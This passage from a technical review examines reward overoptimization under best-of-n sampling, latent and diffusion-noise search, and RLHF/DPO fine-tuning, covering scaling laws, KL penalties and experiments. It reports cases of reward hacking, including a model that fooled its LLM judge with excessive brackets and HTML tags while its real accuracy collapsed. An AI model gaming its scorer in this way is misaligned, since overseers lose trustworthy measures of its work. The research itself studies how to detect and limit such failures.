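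The rejected episodes are essential. On one task, the policy succeeded 42% of the time with the original goal. Optimizing the goal only to make the preferred episodes more likely lowered this to 18%, while the DPO loss, which also uses the rejected episodes, raised it to 57%. The developer can then collect new episodes with the improved goal and optimize it again, which kept helping for up to three rounds.

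Across 17 tasks, the average relative improvement was 72% for one agent and 82% for the other. A few very low starting points inflate these averages. The first agent's median gain was 34%, and its largest gain came on a task where success rose from 1.2% to 7.4%.

The average gains were 74% and 37% in worlds with different terrain and starting positions, so the new goals also helped outside the worlds used for the search. However, most of the comparisons were based on the game's own rewards, which were also used to measure the result. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when the comparisons are systematically wrong. The method also has to start from a policy that sometimes succeeds, because if every episode fails, there are no successful ones to prefer.

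### Searching over a diffusion model's starting noise

A developer can also search over the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. The model removes this noise step by step until an image or a robot's next movement remains. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the output, so the noise can serve as the latent vector.

The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, which draws n random noises and keeps the one whose output scores highest. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried this with image classifiers as the score. The chosen images were easier to recognise but less varied, and the variety shrank as the search grew, an effect the paper calls verifier hacking. As a remedy, it proposes a local search that tries several noises at a fixed small distance from the current one, moves to the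 best and repeats.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient of the score instead. It also optimizes the fresh noise that some samplers add at each of 50 steps, which gives the search about 50 times as many numbers to adjust. One of the scores was Aesthetic Score, a model trained on people's ratings of images. Unoptimized images averaged 5.37. Three minutes of gradient search per image raised the average to 7.20, while ten minutes of best-of-n sampling raised it to 6.53.

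In robotics, *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second policy to pick the starting noise for a frozen diffusion policy. Very different noises can produce the same action, and similar noises can produce different ones, so the value of a noise is hard to learn separately from the value of an action. The method solves this by calculating both values from features of the resulting action.

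This search covers a far larger family of policies than a search over a single latent vector, because the second policy can pick a different noise in every state. If every possible action has some noise that produces it, the second policy can reproduce any behaviour by picking the right noise in each state. In that case, freezing the weights gives no protection unless the developer also limits which noises the second policy may use.

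### How many policies a latent search can reach

A continuous family contains infinitely many policies, but latents that are very close together usually give nearly identical behaviour. Suppose two policies are distinguishable only if their latents are more than ε apart. The number of distinguishable policies in a d-dimensional ball of radius r is then at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^d.

To see why, we can place as many latents in the ball as possible, all more than ε apart, and draw a small ball of radius ε/2 around each. The small balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius r + ε/2. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((r + ε/2)/(ε/2))^d small balls, which equals the expression above.

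With d = 50 and r/ε = 10, the logarithm of this number is 50 · ln 21, or about 152 nats, compared with 6.9 for a list of 1,000 policies. Russo and Zou's limit on the average overstatement, σ · √(2 ln N), rises from 3.7σ to 17.4σ. The developer would need about 15 times as many test episodes as for the list to guarantee every policy's score to within the same margin.

These figures describe a worst case. Many distinguishable latents may lead to equally good behaviour, and neighbouring latents probably have similar scoring errors, so the search has far fewer independent chances to find a large error than there are distinguishable latents. The search also has to reach the latent with the largest error. A random search that draws B latents before seeing any scores has only B candidates. With 1,000 draws, the logarithm is 6.9 nats, the same as for a fixed list of the same length. Bendib and colleagues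 evaluate 200,000 latents in each search, which would give 12.2 nats if all of them were random draws.

Their search isn't random, though, because it generates new latents from earlier ones that scored well. Gradient methods are even less random, since they use the slope of the score to choose every step. A few hundred steps may reach a latent that random draws would almost never find. In the 50-dimensional example, if all latents have length r, landing within ε of one particular latent would take on the order of 10⁵⁰ random draws.

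Suppose true value and scoring error each rise linearly along a direction in latent space, the two directions are at right angles, and each can add at most 10 points to the score. The best of 1,000 random latents then scores about 6.2 points on average, of which 3.1 are true value. Gradient search finds the maximum score of 14.1 points, of which 7.1 are true value. The overstatement and the true gain both more than double, and true value never falls. It can fall only if true value or the error stops being linear, which is likely where the network receives latents unlike those it saw in training.

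### Latents outside the training range

Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Latent-Variable Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization for Offline RL*, tested what happens when a latent search leaves the usual range. One part of their system maps a state and a latent to an action, and is trained on recorded data with latents that resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. Another part picks, in each state, the latent that maximizes a learned estimate of future reward. They normally keep every component of the latent between −z_max and z_max. Removing this limit made performance significantly worse on the four tasks they tried.

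They attribute this to unusual latents producing actions that don't occur in the data. The learned estimate is also least reliable for such actions, so its errors may have led the search to favour them. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Unlike in a pure latent search, both parts keep learning, but a frozen network has the same weakness when it receives latents it never saw in training.

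Sikchi and colleagues avoid very long latents by rescaling z to a fixed length after each step. This costs nothing, since only the direction matters. But it doesn't stop the search from turning towards a direction in which the network's predictions are poor. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* adds two penalties for this purpose. Its search works entirely from recorded data. For each recorded state and action it estimates a weight w, which is how often the new policy would visit that pair relative to how often the data does, and it uses these weights to estimate the policy's return. It then maximizes

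estimated return − λ₁ · E[(w − 1)²] − λ₂ · ‖z − z_start‖².

The first penalty discourages policies that behave very differently from the data, and the second discourages latents far from the starting point.

With a diffusion model's noise, the range is harder to define. In high dimensions, random noise almost always has nearly the same length. For 16,384 independent standard normal numbers, that length is about 128, give or take 0.7. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random draws almost never land near it. Tang and colleagues argue that a search goes wrong when it moves the noise into such improbable regions, where the diffusion model is inaccurate.

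Keeping the length fixed isn't enough. Adding 0.1 to every number changes the length only from about 128 to 128.6, which is well within normal variation. Tang and colleagues therefore split the noise into m short pieces of k numbers each, usually k = 2, and check whether the average piece is close to zero. If M is the length of the average piece, the probability of a value at least that large is at most

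2 · exp(−mM² / (2k)).

With the shift of 0.1, M is about 0.14 and the probability is around 3 in 10¹⁸. A similar test checks the variances and correlations of the numbers in the pieces. The search then maximizes the score plus γ times the logarithms of the two probabilities, averaged over random reorderings of the noise. The reorderings make the tests less likely to miss a pattern.

They tested this penalty with a score that conflicts with the prompt. Maximizing brightness for the prompt "black duck" produced a white duck within 50 steps. In a larger test with many animals, the penalty slowed the search slightly and kept the images closer to their prompts.

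### Tests with a separate judge

Brightness is a deliberately bad score, so the more relevant tests use scores learned from people. Tang and colleagues used three of these: Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore. They optimized one at a time and checked the results with the other two. Without the penalty, raising Aesthetic Score lowered both of the others, which they count as overoptimization. With the penalty, Aesthetic Score rose about as fast and the other two didn't fall. This is encouraging, but all three models were trained on human opinions of images and may share some errors.

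Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, used human judges and reached a less favourable verdict on the same method. They point out that a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image, and prove that keeping the noise close to its starting point doesn't keep the distribution of images close. This also weakens the case for local search over noises, and for any count of policies that assumes nearby latents behave alike. Their own method, MIRA, maximizes

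score − β · KL(images from the new noise ‖ images from the original noise).

This divergence can't be calculated exactly, so MIRA uses an estimate based on the diffusion model's denoising steps. In the MIRA paper's tests, Tang and colleagues' method moved further from ordinary images with every optimization step, despite its penalty on improbable noise, while MIRA stayed close. After 50 steps, a separate measure of the distance from ordinary images was 0.281 for the earlier method and 0.063 for MIRA.

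MIRA's images had a lower Aesthetic Score, but 100 participants preferred them in 80% of comparisons. In one example, the earlier method responded to the prompt "generate an image of a fly" with a high-scoring image that contained no fly. Part of the problem is that Aesthetic Score rates an image without taking the prompt into account. When Zhai and colleagues used HPSv2, which does, and a larger image generator, people preferred MIRA only 56% of the time. Either change could explain the weaker preference.

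GPT-4o also judged MIRA against several other methods one at a time, including best-of-n sampling. On simple animal prompts with Aesthetic Score as the target, MIRA won 80% of comparisons against the earlier noise search but only 62% against best-of-50. The pattern held on two sets of harder prompts. This suggests that the noise search produced worse images than best-of-50, even though such searches reach higher scores, but the evidence is indirect because GPT-4o didn't compare the two directly. The human comparisons don't show at which step quality began to fall.

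The closest evidence for robot policies comes from Sikchi and colleagues, who searched for the best z under the true reward and, separately, under φ(s)·z_r, the imperfect copy that the regression recovers. They started each search from a random z, ran it for 3 million steps on simulated walking and running tasks, and measured the true return of the result. With recorded data, optimizing the copy could improve on the regression's policy, by around 10 to 15% for two of the three models. But when the agent practised in the environment, optimizing the copy sometimes gave a lower true return than the regression's policy. Optimizing the true reward gave consistently better results.

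They suspect that the agent reached states unlike those in the recordings, and that the copy was less accurate in those states. A preference model trained on comparisons of earlier behaviour could fail in the same way. Keeping z at a fixed length would not prevent this, because a latent of normal length can still lead the agent into unfamiliar states.

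## Gradient fine-tuning: changing the weights to raise the score

Unlike latent search, gradient fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights, which may number in the billions, to make its outputs score higher. The two usual methods are reinforcement learning on a preference model's score and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons themselves.

### The two objectives

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

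E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the proxy score of response y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting policy, and λ (often written β) sets the strength of the penalty. At each training step, the model writes several responses to a prompt and the preference model scores them. The update then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far the policy can move in one update.

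If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

With λ = 0.5, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival's by e², or about 7.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a response with zero probability under the starting policy keeps zero probability. This is weak protection, because a language model gives almost any string some probability. With λ = 0.1, a lead of 6.9 points multiplies a response's relative probability by about 10³⁰. Best-of-n would need about 10³⁰ draws to find a response with a starting probability of 10⁻³⁰.

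DPO solves the same equation for the score:

r(x, y) = λ · ln(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO then fits this score to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, in which the constant cancels. Because the policy's own log-ratio acts as the score, DPO needs no separate preference model and no sampling during training. Preference Goal Tuning minimized the same loss by adjusting a goal vector instead of the network's weights, which DPO adjusts.

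### How small steps leave the family

Suppose a model's answers average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 20, and the preference model adds a point for every extra word. The longest of 1,000 answers then has about 165 words. If each fine-tuning step lengthens the average answer by 10 words, the average after 20 steps is 300 words, a length the original model would practically never produce. If people compared only the original model's answers, their comparisons don't cover answers that long.

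The steps add up because each one samples from the policy that the previous step produced. In this example, the KL divergence after t steps is t²/8, or 12.5 nats after 10 steps and 50 after 20. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly quadratically in real training without a KL penalty, so d = √KL grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

The final policy may not belong to any list or latent family that the developer has tested. Fine-tuning can also change action probabilities in almost any direction, so it usually works in an open region of policies. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 implies that, in such a region, nearly every proxy ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

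In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics, with another language model as the judge. Although the judge was given the correct answers, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when nothing restrained the training. In these experiments, a model fooled the judge by writing excessive brackets and new HTML tags. A developer choosing among ordinary checkpoints would be unlikely to encounter such a policy.

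Aouad and colleagues tested the ideal optimum without training a policy, by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt with the exponential formula. The best gold score again grew like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, and the fit was almost as good as for best-of-n sampling. But the starting policy generated all of these responses, so the test can't show what happens once training moves beyond them.

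### The rise and fall of true value

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true value follows

R(d) = d · (α − β ln d).

The slope of this curve is α − β − β ln d, which reaches zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

At its peak, the gain in true value is β times the distance d. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. If d grows in proportion to the number of steps and true value peaks at step 1,000, the gain is gone by about step 2,700.

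The position of the peak is very sensitive to β, as two made-up cases with α = 1 show.

| β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |

Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of preference model, so in their fits a larger model helps only through a smaller β. The formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tried alternatives with a finite slope there, but these fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter.

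### What the KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues also trained with penalties of various strengths. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, widening the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

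Later evidence is more favorable to the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, using GPT-4.1-Nano both as the source of preferences and as the final judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's answers to the reference answers.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond demonstrations | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
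| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

They stopped all the runs early, so a penalty that only had the same effect as early stopping should have added little. But they tried several penalty strengths, while the runs without a penalty had no strength to tune. Some of the gap may come from those extra attempts.

Gradient regularization, their own method, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the weights. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the score. They argue that if the proxy score differs sharply between nearly identical responses, much of the difference must be error, because true quality changes more gradually. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have, and they concede that the method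 could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A proxy that consistently prefers long answers might create such a region.

They also tried resetting π_ref to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, each reset multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/λ), so i rounds of training have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of λ/i. But in practice no weaker penalty matched the resets, so the path of training matters as well as its objective. On a summarization task with a gold judge, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but they did not improve the strongest of the four models.

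Several recent large training runs have dropped the KL penalty, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites such runs and argues that the penalty limits the harm a faulty proxy can do but does not fix the proxy.

### Overoptimization in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate preference model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants that replace its logistic loss, IPO with a squared loss and SLiC with a hinge loss. They used seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

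With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, the win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once. Of the three methods, IPO was the least prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, did about as well, so neither law fits these data clearly better than the other.

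It was hard to tell from the training statistics that a policy would have a low win rate. Within each model size, a policy's win rate had no visible relation to how accurately its implicit score ranked held-out pairs.

Part of the cause is that the loss constrains only the relative probabilities of the compared responses. Suppose the starting policy gives three responses equal probability, and people compared only the first two and preferred the first. A policy that gives the three responses 90%, 9% and 1% has exactly the same loss as one that gives them 9%, 0.9% and 90.1%, because in both the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one. But the second policy mostly gives a response that nobody judged. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the preferred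 sequence became less likely.

Researchers now call this joint fall in probability "likelihood displacement". *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the implicit score not being normalized, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a loss that proved substantially more robust to overoptimization than DPO's. Some displacement may be harmless, though, since in Rafailov and colleagues' main experiments win rates at first rose while the preferred responses became less likely.

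### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

If fine-tuning leads to behaviour that no comparison covers, an obvious remedy is to compare the new behaviour, retrain the preference model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the distances add up, and α and β stay the same. Each round then gains (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

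d · (α − β ln d + β ln k).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round to the peak gains 1.36. Covering the same distance in two rounds would gain 0.94 more than one round does, and covering it in four would gain 1.88 more than one round does.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such a process over four rounds. In each round the current policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a new 70-million-parameter proxy learned from the labels. PPO then optimized the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps. The researchers repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

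Repeating the process reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high divergences when each round restarted from the supervised model, which was trained on demonstrations. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the proxies from different rounds did not clearly help at this size, though combining them helped more with proxies of 160 million parameters.

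The choice of starting policy made a large difference, and restarting from the supervised model in every round was the most robust option. A restart discards any bad behavior the last policy learned, while the comparisons of that policy's outputs stay in the data and train the next proxy to score that behavior lower. However, the policy must also relearn everything useful in each round.

Continuing from the last policy did much worse. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. After long optimization the policy writes much the same response every time, so reinforcement learning can't favour better responses that the policy no longer samples. Starting each round from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but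 runs that had overoptimized badly still didn't recover.

Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended, and that version failed here. But the prediction also assumes short rounds, and Wolf and colleagues' rounds ran well past the peak. Continuing from the last round might work if the developer stopped each round in time.

### Fine-tuning as selection among policies already in the model

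Fine-tuning can also behave much like the selection it seems to replace. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe a language model as a mixture of N policies:

π_w(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x).

On their account, reinforcement learning may leave the component policies πᵢ as they are and change only the weights wᵢ. These are mixture weights, which add up to 1, as opposed to the network's own weights. If each wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate

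wᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄),

where rᵢ is policy i's average reward on the training tasks and R̄ is the mixture's average. Policies that beat the average gain weight, but a rare one gains it slowly at first because wᵢ multiplies the whole expression. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. In the long run, then, training picks the top scorer on the training tasks, just as a developer would from a list.

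To test this, they built models that were mixtures by design. They trained Gemma 3 1B on transcripts of two characters answering multiple-choice questions, each marked A or B. Alice answers the A questions and refuses the B questions, while Bob does the opposite. The model learned to answer as each character about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the choice of character. The model became Alice every time and refused every B question, even though the B questions differed from the A questions only in their label.

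The same thing happened in several variations. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and policies | Tasks used in training | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, Alice and Bob | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Alice and Bob | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, two question sets without labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, policies that reason in English or Chinese | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

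There were six labels and twenty policies, and each policy answered under three of the labels. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other labels fell to zero.

Another experiment used a mixture of policies with cutoff years of 2024, 2025 and 2026, in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. Each policy refuses questions dated after its cutoff year. Training on 2025 questions moved 81% of the weight to the 2025 policy, although the 2026 policy answers those questions equally well. This fits the result about ties, since the 2025 policy had three times the share of the transcripts. Training on 2026 questions then moved 96% of the weight to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, so updating the training tasks each year never helped with the following year.

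When this description holds, the reward on the training prompts determines which policy is selected, but that policy's behaviour on other prompts was fixed beforehand and did not affect the selection. A high training score is therefore no evidence of how the policy behaves on other prompts. The developer has in effect selected from a family of policies without listing its members or testing each one.

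There is little evidence that ordinary models work this way. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the mixtures into their models, which were mostly small and used explicit labels, and found it hard to relax several of these simplifications at once. The description also does not hold when training changes the component policies.

KL divergence gives a rough check on whether training only reweighted existing policies. Moving all the weight to policy i produces a divergence of at most ln(1/wᵢ) nats per response, by the same argument that limits selection from N policies to ln N nats. For Alice, who starts with half the weight, the limit is 0.69 nats. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the divergence passed 200 nats. The winning policy would have needed a starting weight below one in 10⁸⁶ for reweighting alone to produce that, so training must have created behaviour that the original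 model did not contain in any practical sense.

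## Comparing the three methods at equal search strength

Best-of-n sampling, latent search and fine-tuning can each raise the proxy score past the point where the true value stops rising. To find out which overfits most, a developer has to compare them at the same search strength. Otherwise a method may appear to overfit less only because it was run at a lower search strength.

### Which yardstick to use

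KL divergence works well for tracking a single method, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to improve the true value, and far more to overoptimize. Wolf and colleagues' fine-tuned policies exceeded a KL of 200 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10⁸⁷ responses per prompt to reach that level.

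KL also increases with changes unrelated to the score. Suppose a model ends half of its answers with "I hope this helps", and fine-tuning makes it do so every time. If the phrase affects neither the proxy score nor the true value, the divergence still rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Twenty independent changes of this kind would add 13.9 nats, as much as picking the best of nearly 3 million responses. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding very little KL.

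Comparing the methods by their gain in proxy score is fairer because all three optimize that score. The comparison requires the same preference model and starting policy for every method. If two methods reach the same proxy score, errors in the score account for more of the gain in the method with the lower true value.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the true value against the proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger proxy gain at first to reach the same true value as best-of-n, but its true value later peaked at a higher level. Best-of-n therefore seems the better choice for a modest improvement, while reinforcement learning can achieve more if the developer stops near the peak. These results come from one set of language models, with a gold model in place of people, so the size of the advantage may not carry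 over to other settings.

### Latent search against fine-tuning in games and robotics

Gao and colleagues didn't test latent search. Zhao and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on six Minecraft tasks, using the same preference loss for both. Their latent search adjusted a goal vector of 512 numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusted all 86 million weights.

In the worlds used for training, full fine-tuning did better on three tasks, the tuned goal vector did better on two, and they tied on one. For example, full fine-tuning collected obsidian 62.2% of the time, against 57.2% for the tuned goal vector. Averaging the ratios of their results over the six tasks puts full fine-tuning about 5% ahead.

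The researchers then changed the worlds but kept the tasks the same. They moved the agent's starting position, swapped plains for forest, or replaced an iron sword with a diamond axe. The tuned goal did better than full fine-tuning on all six tasks, by 13.4% on average. Much of that average comes from the obsidian task, where the tuned goal succeeded in 8.2% of runs and full fine-tuning in 6.0%, a relative lead of about 37%. With 500 test runs per policy, that 2.2-point difference could easily be chance. Without this task, the average lead is about 9%.

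The advantage may also come from training few parameters rather than from freezing the weights. Zhao and colleagues tested three lighter forms of fine-tuning that train between 15,000 and 393,000 parameters. In the changed worlds, at least one of them beat the tuned goal on two of the six tasks. Full fine-tuning on all six tasks at once also beat the tuned goal on three. Training on varied tasks may therefore protect against overfitting to particular worlds about as well as freezing the network does.

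Sikchi and colleagues compared their two latent searches, ReLA and LoLA, with fine-tuning by TD3, a standard algorithm that learns to predict future reward and adjusts the policy to raise the prediction. Every run started from the policy that regression had picked and lasted 300 episodes. Fine-tuning lost much more performance early on than latent search did. On the humanoid, which has 69 action dimensions, fine-tuning destroyed the pretrained behaviour within a few steps and didn't recover quickly, while ReLA and LoLA improved steadily.

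Part of this early drop comes from the reward predictor, not from changing the weights. TD3 normally trains its predictor from scratch, so its early predictions are poor and make the policy worse. Fine-tuning recovered faster when the researchers had it build on the pretrained network's predictions. They also suggest that penalizing changes to the policy might help, but they did not test this. The runs lasted only 300 episodes, so the results show which method adapts faster, but not which would eventually reach the higher return.

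Both studies relied mainly on true rewards, so they provide little evidence about errors in learned preferences. The Minecraft results mainly measure how well an improvement carries over to new worlds, and the robot results measure how much pretrained skill remains after the first updates. TD3's early drop resembles overoptimization because the policy follows a flawed prediction, but new experience keeps correcting that prediction, while the errors in a fixed preference model remain.

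Zhao and colleagues ran one test with human judgements, on climbing a hill step by step. They trained on 40 preferred and 40 rejected episodes and had people rank the results. In new worlds, the tuned goal got a skill rating of 26.0, full fine-tuning 25.0 and the original policy 25.1, each with an uncertainty of about 1.2. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

### All three methods on image generators

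Image generation offers a better test because there are several preference models trained on human judgements that all three methods can use. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) uses SANA-Sprint, a generator that can produce an image in one step, to compare fine-tuning with a latent search called ReNO, which follows the gradient of the score to improve each image's starting noise. Both methods maximize the same combination of four scores, three of them learned from human preferences. The paper also tests a network that learns to adjust the starting noise, so that generating an image requires no search, and reports best-of-n results as a reference.

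The images were judged with GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image shows the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Method | GenEval score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Best-of-n | 0.79 | 15 |
| Latent search for each image (ReNO) | 0.81 | 30 |
| Learned noise adjustment | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 0.67 | about 0.2 |

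Fine-tuning was the only method that made the images worse. The damage was larger when the generator took four steps per image, where the score fell from the original's 0.73 to 0.62. But the table doesn't compare the methods at equal proxy gain, so fine-tuning may have done worse only because it was pushed further past the point where its images were best. Fine-tuning is also harder to restrain in generators this fast, because the usual KL penalty is impractical to calculate for them.

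The family limits what a search can gain. ReNO, which searches over starting noise, raised the accuracy of an older generator, SD-Turbo, from 0.51 to 0.84 on prompts that ask for two objects. On prompts that specify where the objects should be, accuracy rose only from 0.07 to 0.11.

#### A comparison at nearly equal proxy gain

Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) come closer to equal search strength in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*. They used SD-Turbo with a single target, an aesthetic score trained on people's ratings. They compared ZeNO, a latent search that estimates the score's gradient from small random changes to the noise, with their own noise policy, a network trained to produce good starting noise.

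| Method | Aesthetic score | Generator runs per image | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 6.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-32 | 6.57 | 32 | 44 |
| ReNO | 6.52 | 13 | 43 |
| ZeNO | 6.50 | 482 | 543 |
| Noise policy | 6.46 | 1 | 2.6 |

The proxy gains are all between 0.37 and 0.48 points, but the number of generator runs varies from 1 to 482. The number of candidates is therefore no better than KL for comparing methods. ZeNO evaluated far more noises than best-of-32 but scored slightly lower.

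Shin and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator's weights. This hardly raised the target score with one-step generation. With four steps the score rose, but variety fell substantially, as did the score from ImageReward, a separate preference model that no method was optimizing. Both stayed higher with the noise policy. The two methods trained almost the same number of parameters, about 14 million each, so parameter count can't explain the difference.

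The same pattern held for proteins, where the target rewarded a varied mix of structural elements. A structure is designable if some amino-acid sequence is likely to fold into it. The two fine-tuning methods raised the target only a little and produced far fewer designable structures, and one of them produced none. The noise policy raised the target from −0.85 to 0.81 and kept far more structures designable. Best-of-256 reached only −0.29, so the frozen generator must be able to produce high-scoring structures that 256 random draws rarely find.

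The researchers may have hurt fine-tuning's results by choosing, for every method, the training settings that raised the target score most reliably. A developer who monitored ImageReward instead could have chosen gentler settings or stopped earlier. In *DiT-Air* (2025), for example, an image model fine-tuned on the preference model HPSv2 sometimes produced poor images with very high scores. Stopping early reduced the visible flaws, and the final model was better than the original.

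#### Why the ideal versions are identical

In theory, freezing the generator shouldn't matter this much. Shin et al. and Eyring et al. both prove that choosing the right distribution of starting noise gives exactly the same distribution of outputs as ideal fine-tuning with a KL penalty. Suppose half of all noises lead to image A, with a score of 0, and half to image B, with a score of 1. With a penalty strength of 1, ideal fine-tuning makes B e (about 2.72) times as likely as A, so B appears 73% of the time. If we instead freeze the generator and make the noises that lead to B e times as likely as those that lead to A, B also appears 73% of the time.

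So an ideal search over noise exploits errors in the score exactly as much as ideal fine-tuning does. The gap in the experiments must come from how real training departs from the ideal. Shin and colleagues suspect that changing the weights of a few-step generator erases some of what it learned in pretraining. A noise policy can't do that, because the original generator could have produced every image it produces.

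Eyring and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of images can't exceed the divergence between the new and old distributions of noise, because a fixed generator can turn different noises into the same image but can't turn the same noise into different images. This is compatible with the finding of Zhai and colleagues that a noise close to its starting point can still give a very different image, because the guarantee concerns distributions of noise rather than individual noises. Distributions with a small divergence overlap heavily, while two different noises don't overlap at all, however close they are. A developer who wants the guarantee has to penalize changes to the distribution of noise, as the learned noise networks do.

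### What fine-tuning adds when the score is accurate

The same fine-tuning method can give very different results when the score it optimizes is better. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) studied a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium whose GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 after fine-tuning with GenEval's own object detector as the reward. Using the same detector for training and testing inflates that figure, so Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts and had people check the images.

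In the study, best-of-n with a perfect picker, which always finds a correct image if there is one, must draw about 7.5 images from the original model to match one image from the fine-tuned model. The picker in the main test was a vision-language model that answered one yes-or-no question about each image. With this picker, best-of-16 was 9.3 percentage points less accurate than a single image from the fine-tuned model.

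The average combines prompts that specify a position with prompts that don't, and the results for the two groups are very different. On the four fifths of prompts that don't, a person who looked through three original images found a correct one about as often as a single fine-tuned image was correct. On the fifth that do, a person found a correct image among eight originals only 52% of the time, while a single fine-tuned image was correct 92% of the time.

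Bhatnagar also found 20 prompts that only the fine-tuned model could solve within 128 tries, and 3 that only the original could. Given 1,024 tries at those 20, the original model solved half. So most of what fine-tuning achieved was already in the family, though often too rare to be practical to search for.

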